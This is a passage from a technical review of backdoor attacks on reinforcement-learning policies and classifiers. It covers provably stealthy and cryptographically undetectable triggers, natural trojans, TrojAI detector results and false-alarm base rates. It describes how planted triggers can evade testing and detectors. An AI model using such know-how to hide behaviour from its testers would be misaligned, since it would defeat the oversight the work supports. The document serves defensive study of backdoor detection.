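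Cui and colleagues also prove that a perfectly stealthy policy exists if adding the trigger always produces a state outside the original state space and each targeted state has a single best action. This is possible because a policy's ordinary return depends only on what it does in states that can ordinarily occur, so the attacker can freely choose the policy's actions in all other states. No amount of testing confined to ordinary states can reveal such a backdoor.

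The proof does not cover in-distribution triggers, which always lower the average return. If a trigger appears in a fraction p of ordinary episodes and lowers the return in those episodes by D, the average return falls by pD. For the nine-square pattern and a loss of 1 point, the average falls by about one ten-millionth of a point, which is too small to measure in any practical number of episodes.

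Wei, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning of Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Markov Decision Processes*, make good test performance a formal constraint. Their attacker chooses a policy π and a trigger together so as to maximise the attacker's own reward while the trigger is active, on the condition that

V(π) ≥ (1 − ε)V*.

Here V(π) is the policy's return without the trigger, V* is the best possible return, and ε is the loss the attacker will accept. The trigger slightly changes how the environment responds to actions, for example through tampered motor signals. It can depend on the last few states, so it need not be a fixed pattern.

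The experiment used a random toy problem with five states and three actions, and the trigger could change each transition probability by at most 0.05. The attacker's return was 47 under an ordinary policy, 54.2 with ε = 5%, and 58 with ε = 10%, so the attacker gained more by accepting a larger loss on the ordinary task. When the attacker's goal did not conflict with the task, the policy's ordinary return stayed close to the best possible, so testing that return would have revealed almost no sign of the attack.

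A tester can notice a loss of 5% only by knowing what the best policy would earn, and nobody knows this exactly for a walking robot or a self-driving car. The trigger is also hard to detect in operation. An observer needs about 400 visits to the same state with the same action to distinguish a transition probability of 0.50 from one of 0.55 by two standard errors. Before deployment, a tester could search over small changes to the dynamics, as adaptive stress testing searches over disturbances. The toy problem is too small to show how well this would work on a realistic task.

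### Backdoors that no black-box test can find

With cryptography, an attacker can make the search score completely flat. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). From any classifier h, they construct a backdoored version h′ and a secret key with two properties:

- Anyone who has the key can change any input slightly so that h′ gives the output they want.
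- No efficient algorithm that can only query h and h′ can find even one input on which the two differ, except with negligible probability.

The construction relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The backdoored classifier reads part of its input, such as the least significant digits of the numbers, as a message with a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen output; otherwise it gives the same output as h. To find a trigger, a tester would have to forge a signature, and an almost correct forgery fails the check just as a random one does. The xz backdoor mentioned earlier uses a similar check.

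The theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as most internet security does. It also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and cannot look inside the model, and that the input has room for a signature.

The argument applies to policies with little change, because a deterministic policy is also a function from an input to an output, and a fuzzer together with a simulator is an algorithm that queries this function. If the algorithm can't find an observation on which the clean and backdoored policies differ, every test episode has the same sequence of states, return and robustness score for both, so none of these can expose the backdoor. The same holds for a stochastic policy if both versions use the same random numbers. The backdoored policy also keeps all the natural failures of the clean one, and a fuzzer finds them as easily as before, so in this worst case its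 success with natural failures isn't evidence that it can find backdoors.

Whether an attacker can use such a trigger depends on how much information they can put into the observations. One common type of signature is 512 bits long. An attacker who edits camera images can easily fit this in, since an 84 × 84 image has 7,056 pixels and only 512 of them need to carry one bit each. The nine wall squares in Colorful Memory hold only 9 × log₂ 6 ≈ 23 bits. An opponent with 17 joints makes 170 choices in ten time steps, so each choice would have to convey about three bits. The policy would have to recover those bits from the opponent's movements and remember them until the signature was complete, which would be difficult in a noisy environment.

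The theorem does not apply to the learned backdoors in the experiments above, because training on poisoned episodes is very unlikely to produce a network that checks signatures. The attacker would have to add the check as ordinary code or build it into the weights by hand, and a white-box tester might notice either. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read the weights, but only for certain simple networks with random features and under a further cryptographic assumption.

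A defender may be able to disable a signature-based trigger without finding it, by rounding the observations or adding a little noise to them. This changes the digits that hold the signature, and an invalid signature has no effect. However, the policy must still perform well on the altered observations, and an attacker who expects rounding can store the signature in more significant digits that survive it.

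## Telling an injected backdoor from a natural weakness

Suppose a search finds a grey square that makes a policy fail whenever it appears on screen. An attacker may have trained the policy to respond to the square, or it may have learned to do so during ordinary training. A search for low returns can't tell these cases apart, because it accepts any input that makes the policy fail. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms, where detectors flagged clean models, as a major issue throughout the TrojAI programme.

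### Triggers that nobody planted

A natural trojan is a patch or pattern that acts like a trigger on a model that nobody poisoned. Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for natural trojans in 56 models downloaded from the internet, mostly image and text models (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, 2022). They searched for triggers of the same forms as those in 20 known backdoor attacks and found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing backdoor scanners found at most 65.

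One natural trojan was a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels on a 224 × 224 image. It made an ordinary classifier give the same wrong label to 94% of 50,000 test images. For comparison, Tao and colleagues show a planted trigger of 48 × 48 pixels, almost five times the area. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90% of the reviews. The team traces natural trojans mainly to the composition of the training data.

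TrojAI's own patch experiments, which covered only image models, showed a clearer difference between natural and planted triggers. The team optimised patches to make traffic-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, misread signs. They varied the patch's size and placed it either on the sign or in the background. Large patches fooled clean and poisoned models alike. Small patches on the sign, which had the same form as the planted triggers, fooled some poisoned models more than 80% of the time, but no clean model that often.

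With many of those successful patches, the attack had rediscovered a planted backdoor. When it started from a type of sign that had a planted trigger, 73% of the successful patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Patches that did not overlap with a planted trigger worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. Among these, no small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack.

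The gap between 80% and Tao's 94% is probably due partly to how the models were trained. The TrojAI team trained its classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to cause mistakes, partly so that planted triggers would stand out. Tao and colleagues tested ordinary downloaded models. Someone who downloads a policy can't assume that its developer trained it to resist adversarial examples.

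An ordinary condition, such as the time of day, can also be a natural trojan. In another TrojAI experiment, a model classified satellite images by the type of facility they showed. Its error rate on military facilities differed by about 14 standard errors between images taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and the rest. If such a difference is causal, an adversary could exploit it by choosing when to act, without altering the image. The analysis assumes that the time of day is unrelated to other properties of the image, which may not hold if satellites pass over different regions at different hours.

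### Natural triggers in policies

Neither group tested policies, but policies can have similar weaknesses. The nearest equivalent of a natural patch is a universal perturbation, a single change that causes mistakes when added to almost any input. To find one for a policy, an optimiser would adjust a pattern until adding it to every observation lowered the return. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that natural trojans in image models resemble universal perturbations. Ashcraft and colleagues review earlier experiments in which altered observations or hostile opponents misled reinforcement learning agents. These results make natural triggers in policies plausible, but they do not show how often a small, fixed pattern would be enough to mislead an agent.

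KataGo's weakness to ring attacks is the clearest example of a natural behavioural trigger. Ordinary training could also turn a feature of the surroundings into a trigger. For example, a delivery robot trained in buildings where the charging station is always beside a red door might learn to drive towards red doors. A tester who later saw it abandon a delivery at a red door could easily suspect a backdoor.

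### Evidence about where a trigger came from

The mask-size test in Neural Cleanse relies on planted triggers being smaller than natural ones. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) shows this difference in image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use. The planted trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the image. Triggers reconstructed from the poisoned encoders used far fewer pixels than those from clean encoders and clustered towards that corner. The clean encoders' triggers were scattered over the whole image.

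However, Tao's natural patch was smaller than the planted one. A planted trigger can also cover the whole observation, as in LavaWorld, where it rescales every number. *BEAGLE* (2023) reports that an inversion method that works on one attack may fail on another, so a tester who finds no small trigger may have searched for the wrong form of trigger.

The strength of a reconstructed trigger is no more reliable as a sign of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe a scanner for object-detection models, which locate objects in a picture. Optimised patches could fool clean models more than 50% of the time, while the triggers the scanner recovered from poisoned models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

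One possible sign of a backdoor is a consistent target behaviour, such as always turning left when a patch appears, whatever else is on the screen. A clean policy may show the same sign if it has a default action. For example, a policy that moves forward in most ordinary states may also move forward whenever its observation is garbled. An attacker can avoid leaving this evidence by training the policy to act at random when the trigger appears, as in TrojDRL's untargeted attack.

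**Transfer across states.** A planted trigger should work in many situations, while an ordinary mistake often depends on the exact position of the robot or the ball. But a natural trigger can transfer just as widely, as did the natural patch that fooled a classifier on 94% of images. A planted trigger may also transfer poorly. BadRL, for example, attaches its trigger only to states where a mistake is especially harmful.

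**Absence from clean policies.** The most informative test is to train several policies independently on the same task and show them the suspected trigger. If they fail too, the weakness probably comes from the task or the training method. If they don't, the answer depends on how often a natural weakness of this kind recurs. Let q be the share of independently trained policies that would have it. The chance that k clean policies all lack it is

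(1 − q)^k.

Suppose a natural weakness would make each independently trained clean policy fail the test with probability q. The chance that five such policies all succeed is then (1 − q)^5. With q = 0.5, this is about 3%, so their success would be strong evidence against a natural weakness. With q = 0.1, it is 59%, so their success would be only weak evidence. Testers rarely know q. The comparison also fails if every policy was trained in the same poisoned simulator, since the backdoor could then appear in all of them.

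*Ex-Ray*, another method in the TrojAI report, compares the suspected trigger with the natural differences between two classes. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between images of the two classes, swap the model's answers. It then finds the neurons through which the trigger acts. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural.

Suppose two people differ only in their noses. A patch that makes a model mistake the first person for the second by resembling the second's nose exploits a real difference between them. A yellow square with the same effect does not, which suggests an injected backdoor. In tests on image models, adding a check for whether triggers exploit real differences improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 25% and others' by 2% to 41%. For a policy, a tester could compare observations that lead to different actions, but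 an in-distribution trigger made of ordinary lava squares might well use ordinary features and be mistaken for a natural weakness.

### Why most alarms are false when backdoors are rare

The probability that a flagged policy contains a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 downloaded policies contain a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of the backdoored policies and 5% of the clean ones.

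| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged policies, about 15%, are poisoned. Still, a flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 15%, and a policy that passes has about a one in 940 chance of containing one. A flagged policy would be more likely poisoned than clean only if the detector's false-alarm rate were below about 0.9%.

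Roughly half of the models that TrojAI produced were poisoned, and with that mix, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A detector can therefore look very reliable in a competition and still produce mostly false alarms on public downloads. Nobody knows the true share of poisoned policies, so the 1% here is only an illustration. Small experiments cannot rule out a 5% false-alarm rate, even when they record no false alarms, as PolicyCleanse's did.

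A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both had the rates above and the tester acted only on policies that both flagged, those would include 81 poisoned and about 25 clean policies, so 77% of the alarms would be correct. In practice, detectors tend to misclassify the same models. Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors got wrong. Such models made up 4% to 14% of all clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, which covered images, text and malware but not policies. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of clean models independently, three or more would flag the same clean model only about 0.1% of the time. Some teams' false-alarm rates were probably higher than 5%, so shared weaknesses may not explain the whole difference.

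Clean models that many detectors misclassified tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. Training a model to be robust may therefore make it look backdoored, although the pattern did not appear in every round.

### Detectors that examine weights

Some detectors look for traces of a backdoor in the network without reconstructing a trigger. The simplest use only the weights. One TrojAI detector calculates statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread and largest values. It gives them to a classifier, such as a random forest, trained on policies labelled clean or poisoned.

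Papers usually report results as an AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned policy higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.95 on Randomized LavaWorld, and took less than 17 minutes per round to check all the policies.

A second method applies logistic regression to individual weights. It ranks them by how well each one separates clean from poisoned policies and keeps the best 1,000. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the same weight can be in different positions in two networks that behave identically. The method can sort the weights by size to remove this difference, but sorting discards their positions.

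Its standard version scored 1.00 on LavaWorld and 0.89 on Randomized LavaWorld. On the harder, randomized task, its cross-entropy, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, was 0.69, about the same as for a detector that answered "50%" for every policy (ln 2 ≈ 0.69). The method ranked the policies fairly well, but a user could not have relied on its probabilities.

Both methods did better on LavaWorld, where the networks are much smaller (an average file size of about 0.3 megabytes, compared with 69 for Randomized LavaWorld). Reese and colleagues found the same tendency in other models, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many slight changes. The triggers in the two environments also differ, so size may not explain the whole gap.

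Weight analysis gives a probability but no trigger, so a tester can't replay the result to check it, as they could with a patch or an action sequence. An attacker who knows the method can also adjust the weights to avoid the patterns it detects.

### Detectors that examine sensitivity and activations

Acharya and colleagues instead measure how strongly a policy's decisions depend on each part of its observation. For a set of clean states, their method calculates the derivatives of the action scores and the estimated return with respect to every input. A second network, trained on labelled agents, then classifies the pattern as suspicious or not. In a LavaWorld example, nearby lava counted against walking into it for a clean agent but not for the backdoored one. According to Reese and colleagues, the method reached an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without retuning.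 It needs the network's gradients but no triggered observations.

The TrojAI report lists perfect AUCs for trigger inversion in both environments, but the method its inversion chapter describes for reinforcement learning does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger. The two scores are therefore weak evidence that inversion works on policies.

Other classifiers need only a model's outputs. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) trains many small "shadow" models, some clean and some poisoned, and learns which inputs best reveal the difference. A simpler version trains only on clean shadow models, so it does not require assumptions about the attack. For a policy, the inputs would be observations, and the tester would still have to train the shadow policies.

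Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis use no reference models in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. They recorded the activations of 64 neurons in one backdoored LavaWorld agent during 10,000 episodes without the trigger, a cross of lava squares. For each neuron, they noted the range that contained the middle 96% of its values. Their detector flags a new episode if too many values fall outside these ranges. The best version flagged 92% of episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without it.

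However, Vyas and colleagues compared nine ranges and 80 alarm thresholds and reported the best combination. A defender who had never seen the trigger could not have chosen the combination that way. The experiments also covered only one backdoored agent and one trigger.

The detector classifies episodes, and most of its alarms will again be false if triggers are rare. If the trigger appeared in one episode out of 10,000, only about 0.3% of alarms would be correct. An alarm would also give little evidence of whether the weakness was injected or natural. Pang and colleagues found that natural crashes have distinctive neuron activity too, so unusual activations may only mean that the policy is in an unfamiliar or dangerous situation.

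The table compares what these methods need with their results on policies.

| Detector | Reference material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | Labelled clean and poisoned policies | AUC 0.99 on LavaWorld, 0.95 on Randomized LavaWorld |
| Logistic regression on weights | Labelled clean and poisoned policies | AUC 1.00 and 0.89 |
| Sensitivity to observations | Labelled policies and clean states | AUC 0.99 and 0.98 |
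| Neuron activations | 10,000 clean episodes of the suspect policy | 92% of triggered episodes caught, 3% false alarms |

### Results across the reinforcement learning rounds

Reese and colleagues also analysed the entries for three reinforcement learning environments. The averages below cover only detectors that met a minimum standard, so they overstate how well a typical entry did. The second column shows the number of labelled policies the organisers supplied for training the detectors.

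| Environment | Labelled policies supplied | Policies tested | Detectors | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 222 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These scores are high, but a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can still raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. If the scores of clean and poisoned policies follow two bell curves of equal width, such a detector catches about 75% of poisoned policies while flagging 5% of clean ones, or 50% while flagging 1%. If 1% of policies were poisoned, only a third of the alarms would be correct even at the stricter setting.

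The labelled policies are also a large advantage, because they came from the same environments as the test policies and the organisers had planted the backdoors in both. Somebody who downloads one driving policy would have to train dozens of others, poison some of them and hope that the real attacker had used a similar method. Vyas and colleagues object that most users lack the resources to do this.

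The detectors were less accurate on policies that did their ordinary task well. In Colorful Memory, they were about 95% accurate on policies with lower ordinary rewards and 85% on those with higher ones. In Safety Gymnasium, they were 94% accurate on policies with lower success rates and 84% on those with higher ones. This would help an attacker, who has good reason to release only the best-performing policies.

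The Colorful Memory result is less certain than its published margins of error suggest. The margins were calculated as if the 17 detectors' verdicts on each policy were independent, and the lower-reward group contained only eight policies. Twelve of the 17 detectors misclassified the same policy, which is further evidence that detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

### Whether the origin matters

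A robot that falls when it sees a grey square needs repair whether the weakness was injected or natural, so a safety tester's first task is the same in both cases. Tao and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit natural and injected backdoors equally well, and their retraining method removed the weaknesses they studied while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. Reese and colleagues found that some tools built to catch attackers can also help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. A detector that wrongly reports an attacker may therefore still have found a real defect, provided that it supplies an input that makes the policy fail, but an alarm based only on weights gives the tester nothing to repair.

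A security investigator needs to know whether an attacker planted the weakness. If a supplier or employee did, their other policies are suspect too. The same policy may also contain more triggers, as some TrojAI models had up to four, and repairing only the one the search found would leave the others in place.

The investigator's best evidence is probably outside the network, in the training code, the simulator, the logs and the list of people who had access to them. In Ashcraft and colleagues' experience, planting a backdoor through reinforcement learning seems to require changing the reward function, so an unexplained bonus for entering lava would be much stronger evidence than a detector's score. A dishonest supplier is unlikely to hand over such records, so the investigator may have only the policy to examine.

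The origin of a failure can also affect how urgently a tester should act. Suppose a fleet of robots runs 1,000 episodes a day and fails on a pattern that appears by chance once in ten million episodes. The failure would then occur by chance about once in 27 years, but an attacker who planted the pattern could cause it tomorrow, as could anyone who discovered a natural weakness of the same kind.
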